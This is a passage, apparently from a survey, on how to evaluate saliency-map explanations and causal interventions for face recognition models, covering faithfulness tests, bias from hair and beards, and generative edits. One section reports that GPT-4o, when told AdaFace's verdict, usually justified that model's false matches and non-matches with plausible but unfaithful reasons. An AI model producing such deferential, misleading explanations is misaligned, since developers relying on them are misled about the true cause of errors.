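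One partial solution is to display the small patches of test photographs that have the highest map values in each region. For a classifier trained on data that linked smiling to gender, the top patches from the mouth region showed smiles. The patches help a person interpret the map, but a row of patches showing blond hair may share length, texture and lighting as well as colour, and the display doesn't show which of these the classifier used.

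Some cues have no specific location. Brightness, which made Wu and colleagues' Eclipse pairs hard, affects every pixel of the face. A model that relied on overall exposure might produce a map with colour spread across the whole face, but so might a model that compared every feature carefully.

A saliency map cannot show whether the model responds to a beard or to the jaw beneath it. A black patch over the chin hides both, so the score could fall by the same amount in either case.

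## Testing whether a saliency map is true to the model

A saliency map is faithful only if it matches what the model computes, but nobody knows the correct map for a real face recognition model. A map that highlights the eyes and nose is plausible because it agrees with most people's idea of how to recognise a face. A program that ignored the model and highlighted the same oval on every aligned crop would look plausible too.

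Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, point out that saliency methods often produce similar maps for correct and incorrect predictions, which makes the maps a poor guide to what went wrong. Inspectors who judge maps by intuition may also dismiss the ones they most need. Zhang and Günther prefer the dissimilarity maps from their own method, FAME, partly because they fit intuition better than CorrRISE's, which sometimes highlight the forehead or the background. They add that a map should not highlight background that does not influence the templates. This is true, but someone inspecting a new model does not yet know whether the background has an influence, and a highlighted background might be the first sign of a shortcut.

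### Faces with a known difference

If two photographs are identical except for the nose, only the nose can explain why a model scores them differently. *Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) introduced a test based on this idea, called the inpainting game because software paints new content into a blanked-out part of a face.

The researchers took 561 images of 95 people and defined eight regions: the mouth, the nose, the eyebrows, each eye, each side of the face, and the cheeks with the jaw. They repainted one region at a time in every image, which produced 4,488 edited faces. They then formed 3,648 triplets, each with a probe, a mate and an edited version of the mate that serves as the non-mate.

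Changing the nose in a photo does not always make a network identify the face as someone else. Williford and colleagues therefore kept, for each network, only the triplets in which it did. The original probe had to match the original person at a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and an edited copy of the probe had to match the edited person. For their ResNet-101 network, 543 of the 3,648 triplets passed.

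The saliency method receives the three photographs and returns a saliency map of the probe. The tester marks every pixel above a cut-off and replaces the marked pixels with those from the edited copy of the probe, which the method was not given. If the marked pixels are the ones that matter, the network will now identify the blended face as the edited person. The score is the share of triplets for which this happens.

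A map that marked the whole face would flip every triplet, so the tester also measures the false alarm rate, which is the share of pixels outside the edited region that the map marks. In a 112-by-112-pixel crop with an edited region of 1,000 pixels, a false alarm rate of 1% allows about 115 wrong pixels, and 5% allows about 577. Williford and colleagues chose not to score a map simply by how much of the edited region it covers, because some pixels in a repainted nose may not contribute to the change of identity.

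They compared five methods. Excitation backprop (EBP) traces positive activations back through the network, and three of the others, including Subtree EBP, are variants of it. The fifth, DISE, hides small parts of the probe and measures the effect. They introduced both Subtree EBP and DISE. The table shows the percentage of triplets that flipped for the ResNet-101 network.

| Method | All regions, 1% false alarms | All regions, 5% | Eyebrows, 1% | Eyebrows, 5% |
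|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 98.1 |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4 | 79.2 | 6.5 | 94.2 |
| Truncated contrastive EBP | 16.7 | 58.2 | 6.6 | 64.2 |
| Mean EBP | 14.3 | 62.6 | 1.0 | 78.1 |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2 | 45.4 | 4.0 | 54.3 |

At the stricter setting, even the best method flipped fewer than half the faces. The ranking of methods also depends on the network, so developers would have to rerun the game on the model they are inspecting. On the shallower LightCNN, for example, Subtree EBP beat DISE by 25.0% to 20.2%.

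Subtree EBP scored poorly on eyebrows. Williford and colleagues explain that the method cannot separate eyebrows from eyes if the network represents them together. In that case, a map that highlights both may be faithful to the network, but the game still counts the eye pixels as false alarms.

The bigger problem for an inspector is that all eight regions lie on the face, so no triplet tests whether a method would reveal reliance on hair, background or the edge of the crop. DISE would probably miss a background shortcut, because it places its masks only in the half of the image that EBP rates as most important. Williford and colleagues restricted the masks for efficiency and describe the excluded background as unimportant, and searching there would not improve a method's score in the game.

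They also looked at maps of unedited photographs and concluded that none of the networks they tested used the hair or chin. Experiments on other networks have since found that hair and beards shift similarity scores. The older networks may have ignored hair, or the maps may have missed it. Triplet maps tend to leave out whatever the three photographs share, and nobody had shown that these methods would highlight hair when a model did use it.

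Lu and colleagues object that the game takes a lot of work because someone has to edit thousands of images. Huber and colleagues built Patch-LFW, a test set that takes less work to make, by pasting squares into LFW photographs. Each altered reference image has 27 squares of 16 by 16 pixels in random places. In mated pairs, the squares come from a stranger's photograph and cause false non-matches. In non-mated pairs, they apparently come from the other photograph in the pair, and they cause false matches. Current models hardly ever fail on LFW, so nearly every error on the altered pairs comes from the squares.

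To score a map, the tester restores the original pixels, 5% of the image at a time, starting with those marked on the map as most responsible for the decision. With a good map, the errors disappear early. Restoring a pixel outside the squares changes nothing, so repairing the face takes longer when the map marks the wrong places.

Patch-LFW tests dissimilarity maps as well as similarity maps, and its squares can land on hair or background. However, 27 randomly placed squares cover roughly 40% of the crop, allowing for overlaps, so restoring pixels in random order would also repair many altered pixels early. A map's score is therefore meaningful only if it beats random order by a clear margin. The squares are also crude, each about 23 millimetres wide on the face with sharp edges, and a method that finds them could still miss a change of hairstyle.

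### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion, the most common test, needs no special photographs. The tester removes the map's highest-ranked pixels step by step and tracks how fast the model's accuracy falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so accuracy should rise quickly if the map is accurate. Lu and colleagues adapted both tests from image classification to faces, and used deletion to compare CorrRISE settings.

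The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels removed or restored. With *n* equal steps and accuracy A_k after step *k*, that is approximately

score = (1/n) × Σ (A_{k−1} + A_k)/2, summed from k = 1 to n

Suppose removing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the pixels gives accuracies of 99, 80, 60, 52, 50 and 50%, for a deletion score of 63.3. If another map of the same photographs gives 99, 95, 85, 70, 55 and 50%, its score is 75.9, which is worse. For insertion, higher scores are better.

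Scores from different papers may use different scales. Lu and colleagues judge similarity maps on mated pairs only, where accuracy can fall to zero. Zhang and Günther's deletion scores never drop below 50, which is the accuracy of guessing when half the pairs are mated. CorrRISE can therefore score 23.37 on LFW in the first paper and 56.31 on another dataset in the second without contradiction.

Zhang and Günther's main comparison uses CFP, a dataset of frontal and profile photographs. Their largest network, with 101 layers, is 99.86% accurate on the intact frontal-to-profile pairs. It gave these results:

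| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FAME | 55.82 | 96.24 |
| CorrRISE | 56.31 | 96.07 |
| FGGB | 58.66 | 90.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.91 | 85.21 |

Grad-CAM is clearly behind. The gaps between FAME and CorrRISE, 0.49 and 0.17 points, are too small to show which is better, particularly since Zhang and Günther were testing their own method. They also used their own reconstruction of FGGB and ran CorrRISE with 500 masks instead of 1,000.

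On the neutral protocol of another dataset, AR Face, the test hardly separates the methods. With the same network, deletion scores run from 50.60 to 50.64 and insertion scores from 50.00 to 54.06. Accuracy must have stayed close to chance through almost the whole range, whichever map was used to choose the pixels. The decision threshold may have been too strict for damaged images. Whatever the cause, a developer should check that accuracy changes as pixels are deleted or inserted before comparing the areas.

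As a control, the developer averages the maps of many faces, uses that average for every photograph, and computes its deletion score. The average may score quite well because all the crops have the same alignment. If it scores nearly as well as the individual maps, they are scoring well mostly because they mark where the features of a face are.

### Faces unlike any in the training data

Deletion and insertion both have the weakness of feeding the model images unlike any it saw in training. The model may give a face with blacked-out eyes an almost arbitrary template. If the score then falls, the eyes may have carried evidence of identity, or the black patch may have disrupted the network. Zhang and Günther note that a black square adds sharp edges, which a network can mistake for features. Blurring avoids the edges but may remove too little information, because modern networks are robust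 to heavy blur.

The deletion test may also favour saliency methods that, like the test itself, mask pixels. If a network is oversensitive to masked patches near the eyes, CorrRISE will highlight the eyes and the deletion test will confirm it. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of similarity maps on LFW, the masking methods CorrRISE (87.15) and xFace (87.13) had the two best insertion scores, ahead of the gradient methods FGGB (84.43) and xSSAB (83.69). Artefacts shared by the masking methods and the test could account for some of that lead.

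One remedy, ROAR, retrains the model on photographs with the pixels removed, so that its training data includes images with missing pixels. But retraining takes a lot of compute, and the model being tested is no longer the one the company wants to release.

ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, leaves the model unchanged and changes how removed pixels are filled in. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the hole has no sharp outline that could give information away. For example, if a map always cuts out a beard-shaped hole, the shape alone reveals that there was a beard.

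Zhang and Günther used ROAD, in which higher scores are better, to compare FAME with Grad-CAM on photographs of objects. Which method scored higher depended on how many pixels they removed. After removing 10%, FAME scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM 0.27. After removing 50%, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, by 2.26 to 2.17.

ROAD probably works best on faces when the holes are small. Filling in an eyebrow from the surrounding skin produces an unusual face, but still a face. When half the pixels are missing, the filling becomes a smear, and smears are no more common in the model's training data than black holes. It would make sense to report both the total area and the drop in accuracy after the first 10% of pixels are removed.

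### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested maps a different way, by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and making the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot describe what the trained network learned. Some popular methods for image classifiers failed this test, including guided backpropagation, whose maps mostly trace the outlines of objects.

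Lu and colleagues ran the check on a 50-layer face recognition model. With random weights, CorrRISE produced meaningless maps instead of the usual ones centred on the face, so it does not simply highlight the middle of every crop. But this result was almost inevitable, because CorrRISE relies only on the model's scores, and new weights change the scores. The check is more informative for methods that mix the photograph or the network's activations directly into the map.

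In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder and colleagues (2023) question how much the randomisation test shows. The usual version randomises the network layer by layer, starting from the output. They point out that the lower layers are still trained when only the upper ones have been randomised. Channels with strong activations tend to keep dominating the output, so a faithful map should change only partly. They also observe that maps of pure noise do well on the test, since new noise never resembles the old.

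Comparing saliency maps from a trained network and an untrained one can reveal that a map doesn't depend on the model, but passing this check is weak evidence that the map is true to the model. An inspector wants to tell a trained model that relies on hair from a trained model that doesn't, and a map could pass the check yet look the same for both.

### A limit from theory

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that some attribution methods cannot reliably answer simple questions about a model. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including two widely used ones, integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its feature values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image. It is linear if its values for the sum of two models equal the sum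 of its values for each model.

The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a fairly rich class, as neural networks do. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide how the model behaves near the input, such as whether more of some feature would raise the output. In the worst case, the share of correct "yes" answers plus the share of correct "no" answers is at most 1, which they could also get by tossing a coin.

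An invented example with a single feature shows why. Let *x* be the darkness of a man's chin in a photograph, from 0 for bare skin to 1 for a full black beard, and suppose that *x* = 1. In model A, the similarity score is 0.4*x*. In model B, it rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 0.8 at *x* = 0.5, then falls linearly to 0.4 at *x* = 1. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 0.4 for this photograph, so every complete method gives the chin a value of 0.4 in both. But if the man trims his beard to *x* = 0.9, his score falls to 0.36 in model A and rises to 0.48 in model B.

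The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't establish how often the models people train behave like model B. It also doesn't apply to CorrRISE, Grad-CAM, xSSAB, FGGB or FAME, because their maps don't add up to the similarity score. That isn't a reason to prefer these methods, since they have no guarantee of their own. Developers can avoid the limit by running the model repeatedly on inputs near the original. In the example, one extra comparison at *x* = 0.9 distinguishes the two models.

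Ozturk and colleagues avoid part of the problem by building a network whose score splits into known parts. RRFNet cuts each face into overlapping patches, computes 512 numbers for each patch without seeing the rest of the face, and averages them into a template. For *K* patches, the top of the cosine formula becomes

F_A · F_B = (1/K²) × Σ_i Σ_j f_i · f_j

where f_i comes from patch *i* of one photograph and f_j from patch *j* of the other. Nothing outside a patch can affect its numbers, so a developer can read off the contribution of each pair of patches with no separate explanation method.

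The version with patches of 28 by 28 pixels uses 33 patches, which gives 33 × 33 = 1,089 products. Only 33 of these compare the same place in both photographs. The rest compare different places, such as a cheek and a forehead. A heat map of the 33 matching places is easy to read but leaves out the other 1,056 products in the sum. The network is also still opaque within each patch, which is 4 centimetres wide. Like other explanations built into a model, this one helps only a company that releases that model. Ozturk and colleagues report that the small patches give competitive accuracy and that patches of 56 by 56 pixels give better accuracy than leading models.

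### When two tests disagree

Deletion and insertion ranked saliency methods very differently when Zhang and Günther compared five of them on CFP's frontal-to-frontal pairs, using their largest network. CorrRISE had the worst deletion score (86.46) but the best insertion score (96.81). FGGB had the second-best deletion score (69.10) but the worst insertion score (91.39).

The likely reason is that a clear frontal face contains more evidence than the model needs. A compact map over the nose and mouth may mark enough pixels to restore a match quickly, but removing those pixels does little harm because the eyes and eyebrows are enough for a match. Lu and colleagues describe the similarity maps of masking methods, including their own CorrRISE, as too centralised, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

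Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that conflicts like this come from the idea of faithfulness itself. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation describes the model accurately. But a map that marks the nose in red could mean that the match depends on the nose, that the nose alone would be enough for a match, or that hiding it would lower the score by a particular amount, and each of these claims needs its own test.

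They write three such tests as formulas. For a score *s*, a photograph *x* and a set of highlighted pixels *R*:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), higher is better

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R), lower is better

infidelity = average of (predicted drop − actual drop)², lower is better

One saliency map can do better than another on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Suppose a pair of face images scores 0.60 and two maps mark equal areas, one covering both eyes and the other covering half of the eyes and half of the nose. With only the marked area visible, the score drops to 0.50 for the eye map and 0.30 for the mixed map, so the eye map does better on sufficiency (a drop of 0.10 against 0.30). With the marked area hidden, the score drops to 0.55 for the eye map and 0.20 for the mixed map, so the mixed map does better on comprehensiveness (a drop of 0.40 against 0.05).

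Infidelity tests the sizes of a map's values as well as their ranking. If a map assigns 0.10 to the nose and 0.05 to the mouth, hiding both should lower the similarity score by 0.15. If the score actually falls by 0.25, the squared error is 0.01. CorrRISE's values are correlations rather than amounts of similarity, so this test would mean little for its maps without some rescaling.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite order. The proof doesn't establish how common such reversals are, but the CFP results suggest that related tests do conflict on real faces. They advise deciding what claim the explanation should support, then choosing a test that fits that claim.

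A developer may have to choose between deletion and insertion more than once, because they test different things and an average of their results would measure neither. To find out whether a correct match depends on a man's glasses, the developer needs deletion, which removes the highlighted pixels. Insertion keeps the glasses and removes the rest, so the developer needs it to find out whether similar glasses are enough to make two strangers match.

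Shanklin and colleagues' main case is letters telling people why a bank refused them a loan. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. A method that splits joint effects gives each of them 2. The letter then lists two other factors, worth 3 and 2.5, even though correcting either of the joint factors would have lowered the score by 4. Similarly, if a beard and glasses make two strangers look alike only in combination, a saliency map that splits the effect could rank both below the nose, although removing either one might prevent the false match.

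### Explanations written by a language model

A language model that accepts images can explain in words why two faces match. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain decisions by AdaFace, a face recognition model. They used 200 pairs from LFW, with 50 false matches, 50 false non-matches, 50 correct matches and 50 correct non-matches, and worded the request in three ways.

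| Pairs that GPT-4o judged correctly | Told AdaFace's score and verdict | Told only a score | Told neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| False non-matches | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-4o could evidently tell the faces apart, but it usually justified AdaFace's mistakes when the prompt included the verdict. For one false match, it first gave similar eye spacing as a reason for the match, but when the prompt left out the score and verdict, it listed eye spacing among the differences that showed two different people. The first prompt was leading because it asked why the two images showed the same person, but a developer who wants an explanation of a particular decision would naturally ask that way.

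Sony and colleagues see value in these explanations because they agree well with how people analyse faces, which makes them plausible. But they could be faithful to AdaFace only by luck, because GPT-4o received only the photographs and at most a score and a verdict, not AdaFace's weights or templates. If a developer replaced AdaFace's weights with random numbers, the neutral request would stay the same, and so would the basis for GPT-4o's answer.

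In another example, AdaFace wrongly matched two strangers with a similarity score of 0.2374. Grok-4, a language model from xAI, contradicted that decision by correctly writing that they were different people. It cited the "low similarity score" as support, although the score was high enough for AdaFace to declare a match.

A model like GPT-4o can still provide a useful second opinion on the photographs. Sony and colleagues picked 4,000 pairs especially hard for AdaFace, and GPT-4o classified 74.45% of them correctly, compared with 41.98% for AdaFace. GPT-4o also identified cases where two LFW photographs had different crops, or where a failed detection had left the wrong person in one of them. Developers can confirm these faults by looking at the crops.

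## Changing one thing in the image and measuring the score

If a saliency map colours a man's glasses red, a developer can remove the glasses from the photograph and run the comparison again. This deliberate change is called an intervention. It gives better evidence of what the system relies on than a map does, because it measures the effect on the system's decision, which a map only estimates.

Changing one attribute in an image also gives better evidence than counting errors on ordinary photographs. Suppose a model rejects more mated pairs when one image shows glasses. People who wear glasses are older on average, and their reference images may be older too, so the glasses may not be the cause. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) argues that collected photographs can show only that errors and attributes are correlated, while changing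 one attribute at a time can show that the attribute causes errors.

Deletion tests for saliency maps also alter the image, but the edits described here change a nameable feature, such as a beard, and should produce an image that could occur in real use.

### Setting up the test

The developer first names the suspected cue and the errors it should cause. If a model relies on glasses, adding them to one image of a mated pair should cause false non-matches, and adding the same glasses to both images of a non-mated pair should cause false matches. Writing these predictions down before testing helps because anyone who tries forty edits will find a few that seem to matter by chance.

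The developer then edits only the cue in each image and runs the original and edited pairs through the same model at the same threshold. *AIFR* (2026), a study of portraits altered with make-up or an anime style, sets the threshold for a target false match rate *r* at the (1 − *r*) quantile of the scores of non-mated pairs (images of two different people). With 10,000 such pairs and a target of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The study keeps the original threshold when only the images change and computes a new one when the recognition model changes.

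A deployed system keeps its threshold when a customer puts on glasses, so computing a new threshold after an edit would hide some of the errors the edit causes. If two strangers who both wear glasses get a higher score as a pair, the new threshold will also be higher, and the results won't show the extra false matches.

*AIFR* counts an image as a rejection if the software finds no face in it. Leaving such images out would make the model look better than it is, but an inspector should list them separately from other rejections, because a failure to detect a face doesn't show which cues the recognition network uses.

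Measuring very low false match rates directly requires many pairs. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) avoids this by fitting a normal curve to the scores of non-mated pairs, which had a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.08. On that curve, the threshold is about 0.34 for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and 0.42 for 1 in a million. Both thresholds are accurate only if the real scores also follow the curve at the high end, where lookalikes and relatives score.

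The developer has to test both kinds of pair. Based on the same figures, an edit that raises non-mated scores by 0.05 increases the FMR at a threshold of 0.34 from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Mated pairs in that study averaged 0.71, also with a standard deviation of 0.08. Lowering their scores by 0.05 would cause only about 3 rejections in 100,000, so a developer who tested only mated pairs would see almost no effect. Mated pairs with blurred or old photographs tend to score lower, so the same shift would cause more rejections among them.

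Almost any change to a photograph alters the template a little, so the developer finally adds a control edit. This is another version of each image, with an equally large change unrelated to the suspected cue. Only the difference between the two edits' effects on the score counts as evidence about the cue.

### Adding glasses: an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer sets a model's threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and tests it on 1,000 pairs of images, each pair showing the same person without glasses. The model rejects 5 pairs. When the developer adds glasses to one image in each pair, it rejects 35. When the developer instead adds a patch of the same area to the cheek, it rejects 15. The glasses add 30 rejections and the patch adds 10, so 20 of the 30 are specific to the glasses.

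Chance could explain part of that difference. Every pair goes through both edits, so only pairs that the model rejects under one edit but not the other contribute to the difference. Suppose it rejects 22 pairs only with the glasses and 2 only with the patch. The standard error of the difference is about √(22 + 2) = 4.9, and a 95% interval for the difference of 20 rejections runs from roughly 10 to 30. The interval should be wider if the same people appear in many pairs.

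The developer then adds the same frames to both images in 10,000 non-mated pairs, and false matches rise from 10 to 60. A false match is more dangerous than a false rejection because a rejected traveller can take the glasses off and try again, while an impostor can buy the frames in the account holder's photograph and become six times as likely to match.

The second test also needs a control. Lu and colleagues found that a model can match two unrelated faces when both are masked, so any identical patch might have the same effect. To check this, the developer could run the test again with different frames on the two strangers. If false matches rise to 60 with identical frames but only to 15 with different ones, the model is responding mostly to how the frames look rather than to the loss of the skin they cover.

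However, frames cross the eyebrows and eyelids, which probably carry more evidence of identity than an equal area of cheek, so some of the 20 rejections may come from what the frames hide. Painting the same pixels in skin colour would hide the same features without looking like glasses. If that causes as many rejections as the glasses, the hidden features are probably the cause, and asking people to take their glasses off may be a better remedy than retraining.

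### Widening the crop

In 2025, Sony and colleagues varied how much of each LFW photograph the models received. The full 250-pixel picture shows more of the hair and ears than the usual 112-pixel crop, along with shoulders, background and sometimes other people. They compared face recognition models with foundation models, which are large models trained on general images and usually text. They tested every possible pair in the dataset, which gave 242,257 mated pairs (same person) and about 87 million non-mated pairs (different people). The table shows the percentage of mated pairs accepted at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000.

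| Model | 112 pixels | 160 pixels | 250 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.86 | 99.14 | 32.88 |
| AdaFace, 4 million training images | 98.99 | 99.24 | 56.22 |
| AdaFace, 12 million training images | 99.09 | 99.27 | 77.31 |
| OpenCLIP (general) | 64.97 | 76.83 | 81.73 |
| CLIP (general) | 63.49 | 68.97 | 70.68 |
| BLIP-2 (general) | 78.85 | 82.04 | 41.92 |

OpenCLIP gained almost 17 points as more of the image became visible. Sony and colleagues conclude that general models rely on context around the face. The experiment can't separate the effect of hair, which at least belongs to the person, from that of a background shared by two photos of the same event. A developer planning to use such a model as a second opinion would want to know which one it was using.

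The collapse of the face recognition models is harder to interpret. Sony and colleagues attribute it to background clutter, but the size of the face or its position in the frame may also explain it. ArcFace takes a 112-pixel input, so a 250-pixel picture presumably has to be shrunk first, which would leave a face that filled the tight crop only about 50 pixels wide. The study lacks a control with a face of that reduced size on plain grey. If ArcFace failed on that too, the cause would be size or position.

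The table also holds the FMR constant, so each crop size has its own threshold. It shows how well the scores could separate mated from non-mated pairs, but a product with a fixed threshold might make quite different errors when its software crops too wide.

### Hair, beards and make-up in real photographs

Hair is difficult to edit convincingly, and researchers at the University of Notre Dame have mostly selected photographs instead of editing them. They keep the model fixed and choose test images so that women and men match in hair or make-up. If the gap in error rates between women and men then closes, the difference in hair or make-up probably caused the gap. This method avoids editing artefacts, but it balances only the traits that someone has thought to label.

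In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) masked the outer part of every crop, where women's images rarely show any face. They then paired each woman's image with the man's image that overlapped most with it in visible face area. On mugshots from the MORPH collection, women's false non-match rate (FNMR) fell to the same level as men's or slightly lower. On photographs of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but did not close. Balancing make-up improved women's results further on both the MORPH images of white people and the celebrity photographs.

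Women's false match rate (FMR) stayed higher than men's in the MORPH data. Albiero and colleagues grouped the templates by similarity and found that the faces of different women were more alike than those of different men. They suggested that face shape was the reason.

A year later, *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* gave a different explanation. Beards make men look less like one another, and the earlier matching had left them in. The new study removed all bearded and bald images, then matched women and men by the position of the hair in the crop. It measured the gap between women's and men's scores with d′, the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation:

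d′ = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √[(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2]

For non-mated pairs of African-American people, ArcFace's d′ fell from 0.509 to 0.129. For white people it fell only from 0.246 to 0.185, so hair explains much less of the gap for them.

The selection left 2,127 images per sex for African-Americans and 684 for white people. Small samples can produce small gaps by chance, so the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size for comparison. The random African-American subsets had an average d′ of 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019, which puts the balanced result about 20 standard deviations from the average. The balanced result for white people is only 1.7 standard deviations from its random average. The researchers consider anything beyond one standard deviation very unlikely to be chance, but about a third of normally distributed results fall outside that range.

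The software that labelled the beards was also unreliable, especially for African-American men. In a hand check, it had correctly labelled 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men, but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men. Such a classifier can misclassify shadow and skin pigmentation as stubble. Most of these errors discard usable images, which shrinks the sample without contaminating it much. But in a study comparing bearded men with clean-shaven men, they would put many clean-shaven men in the wrong group.

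*Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* compares photographs of different men who both have large beards, a real-life counterpart to putting the same frames on two strangers. It set a separate threshold for African-American and white men, each at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and held it fixed within each group. When both men in a non-mated pair had large beards, the FMR rose to 4.2 in 10,000 for African-American men and 9.5 in 10,000 for white men. When one had a large beard and the other was clean-shaven, it fell to about 0.3 and 0.4 in 10,000, respectively. But the photographs were sorted by beard rather than edited, so two men with large beards may also resemble each other in age or in other ways.

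The Hadrian test set comes closer to an experiment because each mated pair shows the same man clean-shaven in one image and fully bearded in the other. To guard against wrong identity labels, Wu and colleagues excluded mated pairs that a recognition model scored below 0.3 and non-mated pairs that it scored above 0.7. Some of the excluded pairs may have been correctly labelled but very hard for the model, in which case Hadrian understates the effect of a beard.

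Developers can also change the training data. In *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced through balancing the training data?*, Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024) found 5,000 men with at least 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded photographs each. They trained networks on different mixtures of these photographs, keeping the people and the number of images the same. The table gives the results for white men, where d′ measures the distance between mated and non-mated scores, so higher is better.

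| Training images of each man | Both clean-shaven | One bearded | Both bearded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 clean-shaven | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 |
| 6 clean-shaven, 6 bearded | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 |

Training on balanced data helped with the hardest pairs, those with only one bearded image. But it helped slightly more when both men were bearded, so the range from best to worst grew from 0.60 to 0.65. A developer can't assume that balanced training data makes a model ignore beards.

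In another experiment, the researchers covered the beard area of clean-shaven training images with random pixels. This improved accuracy even on clean-shaven pairs, and in three of the six combinations of race and facial hair, accuracy was higher than with the balanced set. Random pixels don't look like a beard, so part of the problem may be that networks depend on seeing the chin. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that such noise would help wherever it was placed.

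### Synthetic faces with one trait changed

Software that generates faces can produce the same apparent person with a different expression or age, and nobody has to sit for the pictures. Liang and colleagues used a generator that turns a list of numbers *z* into a face. They trained a simple model to predict a trait such as age from *z*, which gave them a direction *n* along which the trait increases. Moving along that direction changes the face:

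z′ = z + αn

where α sets the strength of the change. They turned the head with the generator's own controls and changed the lighting with separate software.

The researchers started from 100 random faces and made six versions of each, a male and a female version for each of three racial groups. They then varied pose, lighting, age and expression one at a time, which produced a total of 10,200 images. After whitening out everything but the head, they formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show two different people.

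A generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so no record can confirm that an edited version still shows the same person. Liang and colleagues asked nine people to rate each pair of images on a five-step scale from "likely same" to "likely different". They dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and used the average of the other five as the correct answer. Raters also flagged faces that looked unreal, and the researchers removed pairs containing the least realistic ones.

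An edit may change who the person appears to be, and human ratings are the main way to address this problem. If raters no longer see the same person after an edit, a low score from the model is not an error. But Liang and colleagues acknowledge that two faces from one starting point may have almost identical hairstyles, and that raters may have relied on them. A model that also relied on hair would then be wrongly judged accurate. The researchers removed the hair with segmentation software and saw similar trends, so this is less of a concern for their results.

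All three recognition models tested were more sensitive to pose and expression than to age and lighting. That ranking depends on how strong the edits were. There is no common scale for comparing a 30-degree turn of the head with a strong lamp from the left, so a developer should base the range of each edit on the conditions expected in use.

Editing a face along one direction can also change other attributes. A generator trained on few images of young people with glasses may add glasses when it makes a face older. Liang and colleagues report such unintended changes and say they get worse when several attributes change together.

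Raters can help check whether an edit changed only the intended feature. *AlignFace* (2026) shows people a reference face and two edited versions, and asks which is more similar overall and which is more similar in one feature, such as lip colour. An inspector could use the second question to confirm that a make-up edit changed the lips but not the nose. The study measures human judgement of similarity, and its images would be little use for testing a single cue because each edit changes between 3 and 15 attributes and the study leaves out glasses and heavy facial hair.

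### Edits by generative models

Image generators can now edit real photographs, so a developer can use them to make counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture with one thing changed. If a system wrongly matched two men in similar glasses, the developer can remove the glasses from both photographs and see whether the match disappears. The developer can also strengthen an edit gradually to find the smallest change that reverses the decision.

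The danger is that the generator also redraws the rest of the face. *Unwarping the Lens* (2026), which presents a tool for removing glasses from video, measured this for several editing tools. It used ArcFace to compare the original face with each tool's full output, and with a version in which only the edited glasses area was pasted into the original photograph.

| Tool | Only the glasses area replaced | Whole output |
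|---|---|---|
| Inpaint Anything | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| The study's own tool | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.893 | 0.625 |
| RAVE | 0.786 | 0.316 |
| IP-FaceDiff | 0.907 | 0.266 |

Removing glasses with IP-FaceDiff lowers the score by 0.73 compared with the original photographs, but only 0.09 of that fall comes from the glasses area. A developer who saw only the total might conclude that the model depends heavily on glasses. Pasting just the edited glasses area into the original photograph solves most of this problem, although the frames' shadows stay on the cheeks and the join may leave an edge.

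A high similarity score doesn't prove that an edit is good, because a tool can get one by changing very little. For comparison, *Unwarping the Lens* uses 72 pairs of real photographs, each pair showing the same person with and without glasses. ArcFace gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.87. Inpaint Anything scored 0.95 on a separate set of faces, which suggests that it leaves much of the eye area unchanged. A test with that tool could therefore underestimate the effect of glasses.

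Real photographs are the best check on an edit, but they are slow to collect, and the person moves between shots. Some of the drop from 1 to 0.87 would occur between any two pictures of the same person. A third photograph of each person, again with the glasses on, would show how much of it. The study also finds that replacing only the frames lowers the score, and infers that ArcFace uses frames as a sign of identity. That inference is weak because the study has no control edit of equal size elsewhere on the face.

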